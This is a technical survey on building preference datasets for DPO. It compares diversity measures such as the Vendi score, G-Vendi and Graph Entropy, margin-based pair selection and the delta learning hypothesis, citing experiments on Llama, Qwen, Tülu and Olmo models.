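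In a synthetic test with 32 possible outputs, Won and colleagues built data that met these conditions, and DPO recovered the target policy better than four alternative losses. The formula can't be followed directly to build real text data, because it requires the target policy's probabilities, which training is supposed to find. But it shows that no single gap between chosen and rejected responses is right for every model and goal.

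Won and colleagues also measure the entropy of the differential information, meaning how spread out it is. They expect entropy to be higher when a dataset rewards many qualities at once than when it rewards something narrow, such as factual correctness. They compared DPO with a variant that raises the probability of chosen responses directly. The variant mostly gave lower entropy, did better on knowledge questions and usually did worse on open-ended instructions. Among the ordinary DPO runs, however, higher entropy did not consistently go with better results on open-ended instructions. For Mistral-7B on Magpie-Pro, the run with the highest entropy, 426, had the lowest win rate on Arena-Hard, 18.5%, while a run with an entropy of 376 reached 22.4%.

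### Why these divergences are hard to estimate

None of the quantities in these theorems can be computed directly from a dataset. A preference dataset usually holds one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, whereas $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are distributions over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1500}$ possible sequences of 300 tokens, so estimating their probabilities by counting is infeasible. One can fit one language model to the chosen responses and another to the rejected ones, then compare the probabilities they assign, but the result depends on how well the two models fit.

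Errors grow with response length. If two models' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.1 per token, they differ by 30 over a 300-token response, and the ratio of the probabilities is about $10^{13}$. The average log-ratio can still be estimated from a sample, but coverage and the constant $Z$ both require an average of the ratios themselves, which depends almost entirely on a few rare responses that a sample will probably miss.

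Won and colleagues tried to estimate $Z$ by sampling, but found that the variance was too high. Instead, they generated responses to 40,000 prompts with the model before and after DPO, trained a third model to tell the two sets apart, and measured the third model's entropy with four samples on each of 1,000 new prompts. This method can also fail. For one of the DPO runs on Magpie-Pro, the entropy was 236, far below the 334 to 426 of the others. Won and colleagues then checked whether the third model ranked responses in the direction that the theory requires. It did so for only 28% of prompts, against 80% in another setting, and they set the estimate aside as a probable outlier.

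## Measuring the spread of a whole dataset

Spread is a property of the whole dataset, because whether an item adds variety depends on what else the set contains. The average margin doesn't capture this. A margin is calculated for each pair separately, so the average would stay the same if a developer replaced a varied dataset with thousands of copies of one typical pair.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides spread into three parts, following a scheme Andy Stirling proposed in 2007. Variety is the number of categories in a set, balance is how evenly the items fall into them, and disparity is how different the categories are. A dataset with 900 coding prompts and 100 cooking prompts has low variety and poor balance. Replacing the cooking prompts with questions about databases would reduce disparity but leave variety and balance unchanged.

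### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measures work directly on the words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the standard lexical measure is the share of n-grams that are unique:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Together, "The total is 12" and "The total is 13" contain six two-word sequences, four of them distinct, so they score 4/6, or 0.67. "The film was great" and "I loved this movie" get the maximum score of 1, although they mean nearly the same thing. Because the score depends on new wording, a random string of words would score very high. The ratio also falls as text accumulates, because common phrases recur, so a large dataset usually scores lower than a small sample of itself.

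Self-BLEU compares each text with all the others and measures how many n-grams they share. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts it from 1 to get a lexical diversity score. For program code, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares fragments of the programs' syntax trees instead of words. These measures are good at detecting boilerplate, such as thousands of responses with the same opening sentence, but they cannot identify paraphrases.

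### Average distance and nearest neighbours

Measures of dispersion start by turning every text into an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, as the embeddings of unrelated texts ideally would be. Cosine distance $d_{ij}$ is 1 minus the similarity. The most common measure averages the distance over all combinations of two items. Another, the Chamfer distance, averages each item's distance to its nearest neighbour:

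$$\text{mean pairwise}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d_{ij},\qquad \text{Chamfer}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{j\neq i}d_{ij}$$

Mean pairwise distance barely changes once a dataset has more than a few topics. Suppose a large dataset is split equally among $k$ topics, with identical texts within each topic and a distance of 1 between texts on different topics. Two random texts share a topic with probability $1/k$, so the mean distance is about $1-1/k$, which is 0.5 for two topics, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

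The Chamfer distance is sensitive to repetition, which the mean largely hides. But the Chamfer distance can exaggerate repetition. If every text in a varied dataset appears exactly twice, each text's nearest neighbour is its copy, so the score is zero.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took their measure from ecology, where researchers describe a population by its effective number of species. A forest with four equally common species has an effective number of 4, while a forest in which one species makes up nearly all the trees has a number just above 1. Texts do not come sorted into species, so the Vendi score works from similarities. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between all $n$ items, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They are never negative and they sum to 1. The score is the exponential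 of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction in embedding space. The score ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to $n$, when all are unrelated.

A small example shows how this differs from an average distance. Set A contains two unrelated texts, each appearing twice. Set B contains four different texts, any two of which have a cosine similarity of 1/3.

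$$K_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&\frac13&\frac13&\frac13\\ \frac13&1&\frac13&\frac13\\ \frac13&\frac13&1&\frac13\\ \frac13&\frac13&\frac13&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Two of the six distances in A are 0 and four are 1, so the mean is 0.667. All six distances in B are 0.667, so the mean is the same. The eigenvalues of $K_A/4$ are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the Vendi score of A is $\exp(\log 2)=2$. The eigenvalues of $K_B/4$ are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The first reflects what all four texts have in common, and the other three correspond to separate ways they differ. The Vendi score of B is $\exp(\tfrac12\log 2+\tfrac12\log 6)=\sqrt{12}\approx 3.46$.

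| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Chamfer distance | 0 | 0.667 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 3.46 |
| Determinant of $K$ | 0 | 0.593 |

The Vendi score also depends on whether features vary independently. Suppose half the responses in a dataset are about law and half about cooking, and half are lists and half are prose. Two responses have a similarity of 1 if they share both topic and format, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. If every law answer is a list and every cooking answer is prose, the mean distance in a large dataset is 0.5 and the Vendi score is 2. If topic and format vary independently, the mean distance is still 0.5, but the Vendi score rises to 2.83.

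The Vendi score weights items by how common they are, so copying a whole dataset leaves its score unchanged, but copying only part of it changes the score. Ninety copies of one text and ten of an unrelated one score 1.38, whereas equal numbers of each would score 2. Because of this weighting, adding new kinds of data can lower the score. Friedman and Dieng prove that when two unrelated sets of equal size are combined, the score is twice the geometric mean of their separate scores. Adding a uniform set of arithmetic prompts with a score of 4 to an equally large, unrelated set of chat prompts with a score of 100 therefore gives $2\sqrt{400}=40$, less than half the chat prompts' original score, even though the combined dataset still contains all of them.

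*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) turns this weighting into a choice by defining a family of scores with an order $q$:

$$\text{Vendi}_q=\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original score is the limit as the order $q$ approaches 1. A small $q$ gives more weight to rare items, and at infinite $q$ the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue. Set A scores 2 at every order, whereas set B scores 3.73 at $q=0.5$, 3 at $q=2$ and 2 at infinity. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplication. But at infinite order, exact copies can get the same score as different texts that have something in common, as sets A and B do.

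Agreement between the Vendi score and mean pairwise distance only weakly confirms a result. As *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* points out, both come from the same similarity matrix, so an error in the embeddings affects both.

### The log-determinant

The determinant of $K$ is the product of its eigenvalues. Geometrically, it is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the embeddings. Set A spans only two directions, so its box is flat and has no volume. Because the determinant can be zero, researchers usually add a small constant $\epsilon$ before taking the logarithm:

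$$\text{LogDet}=\log\det(K+\epsilon I)$$

The log-determinant rewards items whose embeddings point in a direction no other item covers. A single exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, however varied the rest of the set. Even without duplicates, the determinant is zero when a dataset has more items than embedding dimensions. For example, 10,000 texts with 384-dimensional embeddings produce at least 9,616 zero eigenvalues. At $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, these contribute about −133,000 to the score, so scores are not comparable across datasets of different sizes.

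The determinant is more useful for choosing which item to add next. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a candidate with embedding $z$ increases the squared volume by a proportion equal to the candidate's leverage score, $z^{\top}G^{-1}z$, where $G$ summarises the directions already in the pool. If 90% of the pool lies along one direction and 10% along another, a candidate along the first scores about 1.1 and one along the second 10. A candidate in an entirely new direction can score 100,000, depending on a small constant in $G$. Garbled text may well lie in such a direction, so the method needs a separate quality check.

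Ma and colleagues used leverage scores to select half of a web corpus for pre-training. Their selection had a Vendi score of 204, compared with 168 for a random half. A model with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 48.2% on seven tests when trained on the selection and 47.7% when trained on the random half.

### Diversity of gradients

Embeddings describe what a text is about, which may not be what a model learns from it. G-Vendi, which Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Prismatic Synthesis*, replaces the embedding with a gradient. For an input $x$ and output $y$, a small proxy model with parameters $\theta$ supplies the vector

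$$g(x,y)=\frac{-\nabla_\theta\log P(y\mid x;\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\log P(y\mid x;\theta)\rVert}$$

A random projection reduces this vector to 1,024 numbers, and G-Vendi is the Vendi score of the reduced vectors. The reasoning is that a training step on one example lowers the loss on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, so examples whose gradients point in many directions should help on many kinds of test.

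*Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) uses a simpler version, 1 minus the mean cosine similarity of the gradients. Like mean pairwise distance, this measure cannot distinguish sets A and B.

To test G-Vendi, Jung and colleagues trained more than 300 models on subsets of synthetic data for either mathematics or natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All subsets for a task came from one pool, which kept quality about equal. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and performance on benchmarks unlike the training data.

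| Measure | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of two-word n-grams | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Mean pairwise distance of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Entropy of skill tags | 0.81 | – |
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |

A second experiment shows why gradients did better. Jung and colleagues generated two sets of 10,000 math problems. One came from many example problems but few personas, which gave it more kinds of reasoning. The other came from few example problems but many personas, which gave it more topics and phrasings. The model trained on varied reasoning scored 54.8, and the other scored 38.2. G-Vendi was also higher for the varied-reasoning set (63.2 against 51.9), but the embedding Vendi score was lower (22.0 against 24.5). Individual problems show the same effect. For a problem about Pokémon cards, the closest match in embedding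 space was also about Pokémon cards, while the closest match in gradient space was about lemons but had similar solution steps.

G-Vendi depends on the proxy model. Replacing the instruction-tuned proxy with its base version lowered the correlation on mathematics from 0.90 to 0.77. Wrong answers can also produce unusual gradients and so raise the score. Jung and colleagues warn that the correlation appears only when data quality is carefully controlled, so G-Vendi can't rank two datasets that came from different processes.

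Selecting data for a high G-Vendi score improves performance less than one might expect from those correlations. In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) selected pre-training documents this way and raised the score by 489 on a sample of 500,000, but benchmark performance rose by only 0.4 to 0.5 points over random selection. When they also optimised for quality, the gain was 1.4 to 1.5 points.

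### Tags, clusters and judges

Semantic measures assign texts to categories that people can interpret. A language model can tag each prompt with a topic, an instruction type or a required skill. If a share $p_c$ of the tags is of type $c$, the diversity is the entropy of the tags:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Tag entropy rewards variety and balance but ignores disparity, so 50 tags for kinds of Python question can score as high as 50 tags ranging from coding to poetry. The result also depends on how specific the tags are. Splitting "writing" into "emails", "essays" and "speeches" raises the entropy even though the texts are the same.

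A judge model can form the categories by comparing texts. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), a judge compares responses to the same prompt in pairs and links a pair only if it finds them similar in both presentation orders. All responses connected by links, directly or through others, form one cluster. If four responses form clusters of two, one and one, the entropy is 1.04, or 75% of the maximum for four responses. A weakness of this method is that if the first response resembles the second and the second resembles the third, all three are in one cluster, even if the first and third have little in common.

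*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) replaces the general-purpose judge with a model trained to score whether two responses to a prompt are meaningfully distinct. Both approaches compare texts in pairs, which is practical for a handful of candidates but not for a dataset of 60,000, since four responses require six comparisons and 60,000 texts require about 1.8 billion.

*Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o as a judge to grade each new preference pair for quality and diversity, and regenerates the pair if the grade is too low. A judge that sees one pair at a time can assess how the two responses differ, but it can't detect that thousands of other pairs are nearly the same as this one.

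### Testing the measures against known diversity

A measure can predict benchmark results for reasons unrelated to diversity, so Su and colleagues tested how the measures respond to controlled changes in diversity. They sorted 21 embedding-based measures into four families, based on distances, geometry, distributions and graphs. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, and varied one component of diversity within each sequence. To vary variety, they raised the number of categories from 10 to 50. To vary balance, they moved from equal-sized categories to one category holding half the items. To vary disparity, they kept 50 categories but drew them from between 10 and 50 broader domains.

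Su and colleagues tested whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order. They repeated each test with five random seeds and counted a measure as performing well if its average rank correlation with the true order was at least 0.9 for all three components and varied little between seeds. On simulated points, six measures met this standard: the Vendi score, Rényi kernel entropy (the logarithm of the Vendi score of order 2), DCScore, Graph Entropy, mean pairwise distance and the log-determinant. Only the first four met it at every embedding size tested.

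None of the 21 measures passed on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph Entropy had the highest average correlation, 0.88, followed by cluster inertia (the spread of items around the centres of their clusters) at 0.85, Chamfer distance at 0.82 and the Vendi score at 0.77. Mean pairwise distance had an average correlation about half as high as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The log-determinant's correlation with disparity dropped from 1.00 on simulated data to 0.24. Some of this decline reflects noise in the test, since about 18% of the sentences checked had no clear connection to their assigned topic.

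Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy as the best single measure, with the Vendi score as an alternative that takes much less compute. For variety, they suggest Chamfer distance or MST dispersion, which is the total length of the shortest network that connects all items. They also recommend MST dispersion for disparity, but its correlation there averaged only 0.70 over three embedding models.

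Graph Entropy ignores the overall scale of the distances between items, a weakness this benchmark would not reveal. For each item, it divides the distances to all other items by their sum, takes the entropy of these shares, and adds up the entropies over the dataset, so multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. Four near-paraphrases with cosine similarities of 0.99 get the same Graph Entropy as four unrelated texts, 4.39, while their Vendi scores are 1.05 and 4. Because Graph Entropy measures how even the distances are, it needs to be paired with a metric that measures how large they are.

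*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) provides a Python tool that computes 22 measures of diversity and uses mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score and Graph Entropy by default. The paper tests these three on 1,000 texts from news articles alone, then on mixtures of two, three and four sources. As sources were added, the Vendi score rose from 90 to 203 and mean pairwise distance from 0.81 to 0.95. Graph Entropy rose only from 6,898 to 6,902, with a slight dip at two sources. Its maximum for 1,000 items is about 6,907, so the news articles alone were already within 0.2% of it.

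### Embedding model, sample size and text length

The embedding model determines what counts as a difference. Su and colleagues used the emb-diversity tool to compare about 800 human essays with a similar number by language models on the same topics. With a semantic embedding, the Vendi scores were 89 for the human essays and 84 for the model essays. With an embedding trained to represent writing style, they were 3.3 and 1.6. The two groups covered nearly the same range of meaning, but the human essays varied much more in style. Scores from different embeddings cannot be compared with each other, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares Vendi scores only under a single embedding model.

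Results differ even among semantic embedding models. In the Wikipedia test, mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with a second, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third.

Most of these measures depend on sample size. In the persona experiment by Jung and colleagues, going from 10,000 to 50,000 problems of the same type raised G-Vendi from 63 to 104 and the embedding Vendi score from 22 to 31. Comparing a filtered dataset with the larger original therefore makes filtering look harmful to diversity, so a fair comparison uses a random subset of the same size. The Vendi score of cosine similarities also cannot exceed the number of embedding dimensions, so 60,000 entirely different prompts score at most 384 with a 384-dimensional model. At that scale, the score is better read as an effective number of directions than of distinct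 texts.

Length is a further confounder. When Lee and colleagues selected documents for a high embedding Vendi score, the selection averaged 827 tokens per document, against 1,230 for a random sample. They suggest that this happens because embedding models average over a text's tokens. Cutting all texts to 768 tokens before embedding them narrowed the gap, raising the selection's average document length to 1,136 tokens. In the emb-diversity test on mixed sources, Su and colleagues used only texts of 201 to 300 characters to limit this effect. In preference data, judges favour long answers, so the chosen responses may be longer than the rejected ones, and a difference in their measured spread may come from length alone. Su and colleagues' benchmark is of little help here because its texts are single sentences.

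### What to embed in preference data

A preference pair contains three texts, so measuring a preference dataset requires a choice that instruction data doesn't.

| Embedded text | What the spread describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The range of tasks | Ignores the responses |
| Chosen responses | The range of answers that training favours | Largely follows the prompts |
| Both responses | The range of all answers in the data | Rises when the rejected responses are bad in many ways |
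| Chosen minus rejected | The range of contrasts between good and bad | Unreliable when the two responses are nearly identical |

Response diversity can distinguish between datasets built on the same prompts, such as the nine that Melikidze and colleagues compared, but prompt diversity can't. However, responses to different prompts differ mainly because the questions do. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) avoids this problem by computing a Vendi score for the responses to each question and averaging the scores. The average measures diversity among responses to the same prompt, not across the dataset. It can be surprisingly low, and was 1.52 when Nguyen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write an argumentative essay 15 times for each prompt.

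Embedding the prompt and response together is a compromise. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) embeds math questions together with solutions written using up to 64 problem-solving strategies. The Vendi score rose with the number of strategies, but the model's later performance did not always rise with the score. The shared question text makes solutions to the same question look more alike than they are.

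The difference between the two embeddings is closest to what DPO learns from, since each update follows the chosen response's gradient minus the rejected one's. Normalising this difference of gradients and taking the Vendi score would give a version of G-Vendi for preference pairs, but it would count contradictory pairs as duplicates, which is a serious flaw. Suppose two pairs contain the same short and long answers with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, so that their difference vectors are exact opposites. Their cosine similarity is −1, the eigenvalues of $K/2$ are 1 and 0, and the Vendi score is 1. Mean pairwise distance gives them the maximum value of 2, which treats the contradiction as diversity.

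The training experiments behind these measures did not use preference data. Jung and colleagues validated G-Vendi on supervised fine-tuning, while Ma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues worked with pre-training corpora. Su and colleagues' benchmark involved no training. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate every text in the dataset, whereas DPO teaches it to move away from half of the responses, and anything that both responses in a pair share largely cancels out. A measure that predicts gains in supervised training may therefore fail on preference pairs.

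Spread and margin can also vary independently. If four pairs all ask for a conversion from miles to kilometres, and each has a correct answer scored 9 and a refusal scored 2, the average margin is 7. But if the prompts have cosine similarities of 0.95, their Vendi score is only 1.22. Four unrelated prompts, about a sonnet, a tax form, a software bug and a recipe, have a Vendi score of 4, but if each has two competent answers scored 7.2 and 7.0, the average margin is 0.2. Replacing the weaker answer to each of these four prompts with a refusal scored 2 raises the average margin to 5.2 and leaves the prompts' Vendi score unchanged. Every pair then contains the same contrast, between answering and refusing, which only a measure of the differences between responses could detect.

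## The view that a large margin explains the gains

Supporters of the margin view argue that pairs with a wide gap in quality are better for training because their labels are more likely to be correct. Suppose a scorer's errors on individual responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scorer will rank two responses wrongly 36% of the time if one is really better by half a point, but only 2% of the time if it is better by three points. DPO treats every label as correct, so each mislabeled pair trains the model to prefer the worse response. Such pairs may be common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one in 20% to 30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets.

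The second part of the argument is that a large margin gives a clearer signal. Two responses of nearly equal quality still differ in wording, length and format, so a label on such a pair mostly rewards those incidental differences. When the gap in quality is wide, quality should account for more of the difference between the responses.

### How noise shrinks the learned parameters

Deng and colleagues state the argument about labels mathematically. They assume that a response's true reward is a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\omega^*$. If $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the true margin is $\langle\Delta\phi,\omega^*\rangle$. The labeller prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(\langle\Delta\phi,\omega^*\rangle+\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is a random error in the margin. Training then fits weights $\omega$ to the labels.

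The errors do not cancel out, because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends. If the true margin is 2 and there is no noise, the better response wins 88% of the time. If $\zeta$ is equally likely to be +3 or −3, the better response wins 99% of the time in one case and 27% in the other, or 63% on average. A model fitted only to the labels estimates a margin of 0.54 instead of 2. As the noise grows, the average probability approaches 50% and the fitted weights approach zero. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage.

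Selecting pairs with large observed margins, $\langle\Delta\phi,\omega^*\rangle+\zeta$, counteracts the shrinkage in two ways. Errors seldom reverse the preference in these pairs, so fewer labels are wrong. Pairs with positive errors are also more likely to be selected, so their labels look more decisive than the true margins justify, which inflates the fitted weights. If the model can rank all the selected pairs correctly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training needs regularisation or early stopping to keep them from becoming too large.

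The theory does not show that inflation and shrinkage balance, or how many pairs to keep. Shrinkage that reduced all weights equally would also do little harm, since the model would rank responses in the same order and a smaller $\beta$ could restore the size of the policy change. The main practical reason for selection is therefore to remove wrong labels.

### Bayesian aggregation

External and implicit margins often disagree, so Deng and colleagues combine them. They convert each margin $m_i$ into a rough probability $p_i$ that the label is right, then merge the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

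$$p_i=\frac{\operatorname{clip}(m_i,L,U)-L}{U-L},\qquad P=\frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i+\prod_i(1-p_i)}$$

The clip function replaces margins below $L$ with $L$ and margins above $U$ with $U$. Deng and colleagues set $L$ to −2 and let $U$ depend on the data. If $U$ is 6, a margin of 4 becomes a probability of 0.75. Two margins of 4 give a combined probability of 0.9, but a margin of 4 and a margin of 0 give 0.5. If either margin is −2 or lower and the other is below 6, the combined probability is 0, so a low margin from one source can rule out a pair that has a high margin from the other.

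The method, called BeeS, keeps the pairs with the highest $P$. It is stricter than Bayes' rule requires. In this example, a margin of zero becomes 0.25 rather than 0.5, so a tie counts as evidence against the pair. The formula also assumes that the sources err independently.

### Results with selected subsets

Deng and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. The table gives the win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

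| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Highest combined probability | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Each margin on its own did worse than random selection on one dataset, while the combination did well on all three. Training on the pairs with the most negative margins reduced the loss about as quickly as training on those with the most positive ones. The model therefore learned wrong preferences about as easily as right ones, which supports the concern about flipped labels.

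The main experiments used 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, and two versions of Llama-3-8B. One dataset contained UltraFeedback's original responses, and the other, Llama-UltraFeedback, contained the best and worst of five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Model and data | Before DPO | Random 10% | BeeS 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
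| Base, UltraFeedback | 9.6% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.9% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 9.6% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 22.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

The selected pairs beat random subsets of the same size by 5 to 10 points. Deng and colleagues also report gains of 3 to 8 points over the full dataset across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. That range fits their results only if one counts the larger of the gains in raw and length-controlled win rate for each model. The length-controlled gains range from 0.2 points for Qwen-2.5-14B to 8.0 for Mistral-7B.

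These results are good evidence that much of UltraFeedback is unnecessary and some of it harmful, but weaker evidence that large margins cause the gains, because the experiments did not hold the quality of the chosen responses constant. The full dataset also includes pairs with negative margins, so part of the gain may come from removing mislabelled pairs rather than from favouring larger margins among the correctly labelled ones.

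Selection also helped with online data. In each of three rounds, the model generated five responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The standard method pairs the responses that one reward model scores highest and lowest, so each pair already has the widest gap available for its prompt. Training on only 5,000 selected pairs per round, instead of all 20,000, still raised the final length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base model and from 44.5% to 48.5% for the instruct model.

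Even with large-margin pairs, training can go wrong when $\beta$ is too low. With $\beta$ lowered to 0.01, training on 3,000 selected pairs from Llama-UltraFeedback worked as well as training on the full dataset. But when Deng and colleagues used the same $\beta$ with 6,000 large-margin pairs from the original UltraFeedback, the models sometimes produced repetitive or chaotic text, and win rates fell by more than 10 points.

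### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a preference pair can improve a model even if the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected one. They call this difference in quality the delta.

In a simple experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response before this training. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO with three headings chosen over two raised the average to 81.1, while DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1. Pairing responses with three headings each left it almost unchanged at 6.1. When three headings were chosen over two, the model learned to write more headings, but nothing in the pairs indicated how many were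 enough, so it went far beyond anything in the data.

The effect was smaller for general quality. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen responses lowered the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining preference pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

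Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on the full post-training recipe of Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data came from the responses of many strong models, with GPT-4o as judge. They kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without a judge. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5. Training on the original preference data gave 63.0.

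The label in this recipe depends only on model size, and GPT-4o agreed with it for 80.5% of the pairs. Relabelling the data with GPT-4o did not help, giving an average of 62.9. This finding fits poorly with the argument about flipped labels, since GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of the labels and they did no apparent harm. This may be because scattered errors partly cancel across a large dataset, whereas the most negative pairs in Deng and colleagues' experiments were nearly all wrong.

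### Why a gap between weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier defined by a vector of weights. A student with weights $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a worse one, $\theta_r$. If both teachers' vectors have length 1, training moves the student on average in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities of the student and the two teachers to the perfect classifier. The student starts to improve if

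$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 N>0$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. The first term is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are worse than the student. The second term is usually small, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

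If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60% (cosine similarities of 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31), at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But the improvement can be tiny. If all the errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy along this path peaks at about 80.2%, and very long training would lower it towards 57%. The theorem explains how a student can learn from weaker teachers, but not why Tülu gained six points. It also depends on the student and teachers making unrelated errors, which is doubtful for language models trained on similar text.

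### How large the gap needs to be

To vary the gap, Geng and colleagues formed all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. After DPO on each dataset, Tülu's performance rose with the average gap in score up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. The 0.55 figure is an average over a dataset, so individual pairs may have much wider gaps, or negative ones.

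Three datasets did not fit this pattern. Pairing the 1.5B model with the 0.5B model improved Tülu less than expected from the gap, possibly because the chosen responses were far below Tülu's own level. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse despite the positive gap, and the probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the student model's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

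They also tested chosen quality by grouping the datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and comparing the best result from each group. Gains from DPO grew until the chosen responses reached about the student's level, then changed little. Supervised fine-tuning helped only when the responses came from stronger models, and even with the 72B model's responses it gave a smaller gain than DPO with 3B responses. Using the best result slightly favours larger models, since the 72B group contains six datasets and the 1.5B group only one. The levelling-off is more convincing because it appeared despite this advantage.

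A model that is better on average can be worse on a specific quality. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, is easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers) than the 1.5B model. After training on the 3B-over-1.5B data, Tülu's average on three tests of jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original preference data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may account for some of the drop.

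### Use in Olmo 3, and mixed results elsewhere

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, used this approach for their reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 prompts, each with a chosen response from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses made the model worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 7B model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7. Reinforcement learning after DPO brought the average to 74.1, compared with 71.9 when it followed supervised fine-tuning directly. These results come from single runs. Because the chosen responses came from a strong model, the experiment supports learning from contrast but doesn't test whether weak chosen responses are enough. DeltaQwen, the rule that Melikidze and colleagues tested, builds its pairs the same way.

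For Olmo 3's non-reasoning models, the developers combined such pairs with pairs labelled by a judge and found that the two types complemented each other. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model trained on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs. At first, DPO lowered its accuracy below that of the supervised model. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance work among its specialised subnetworks, DPO improved its helpfulness while preserving its reasoning. Problems unrelated to the data can therefore hide the benefit of a useful gap.

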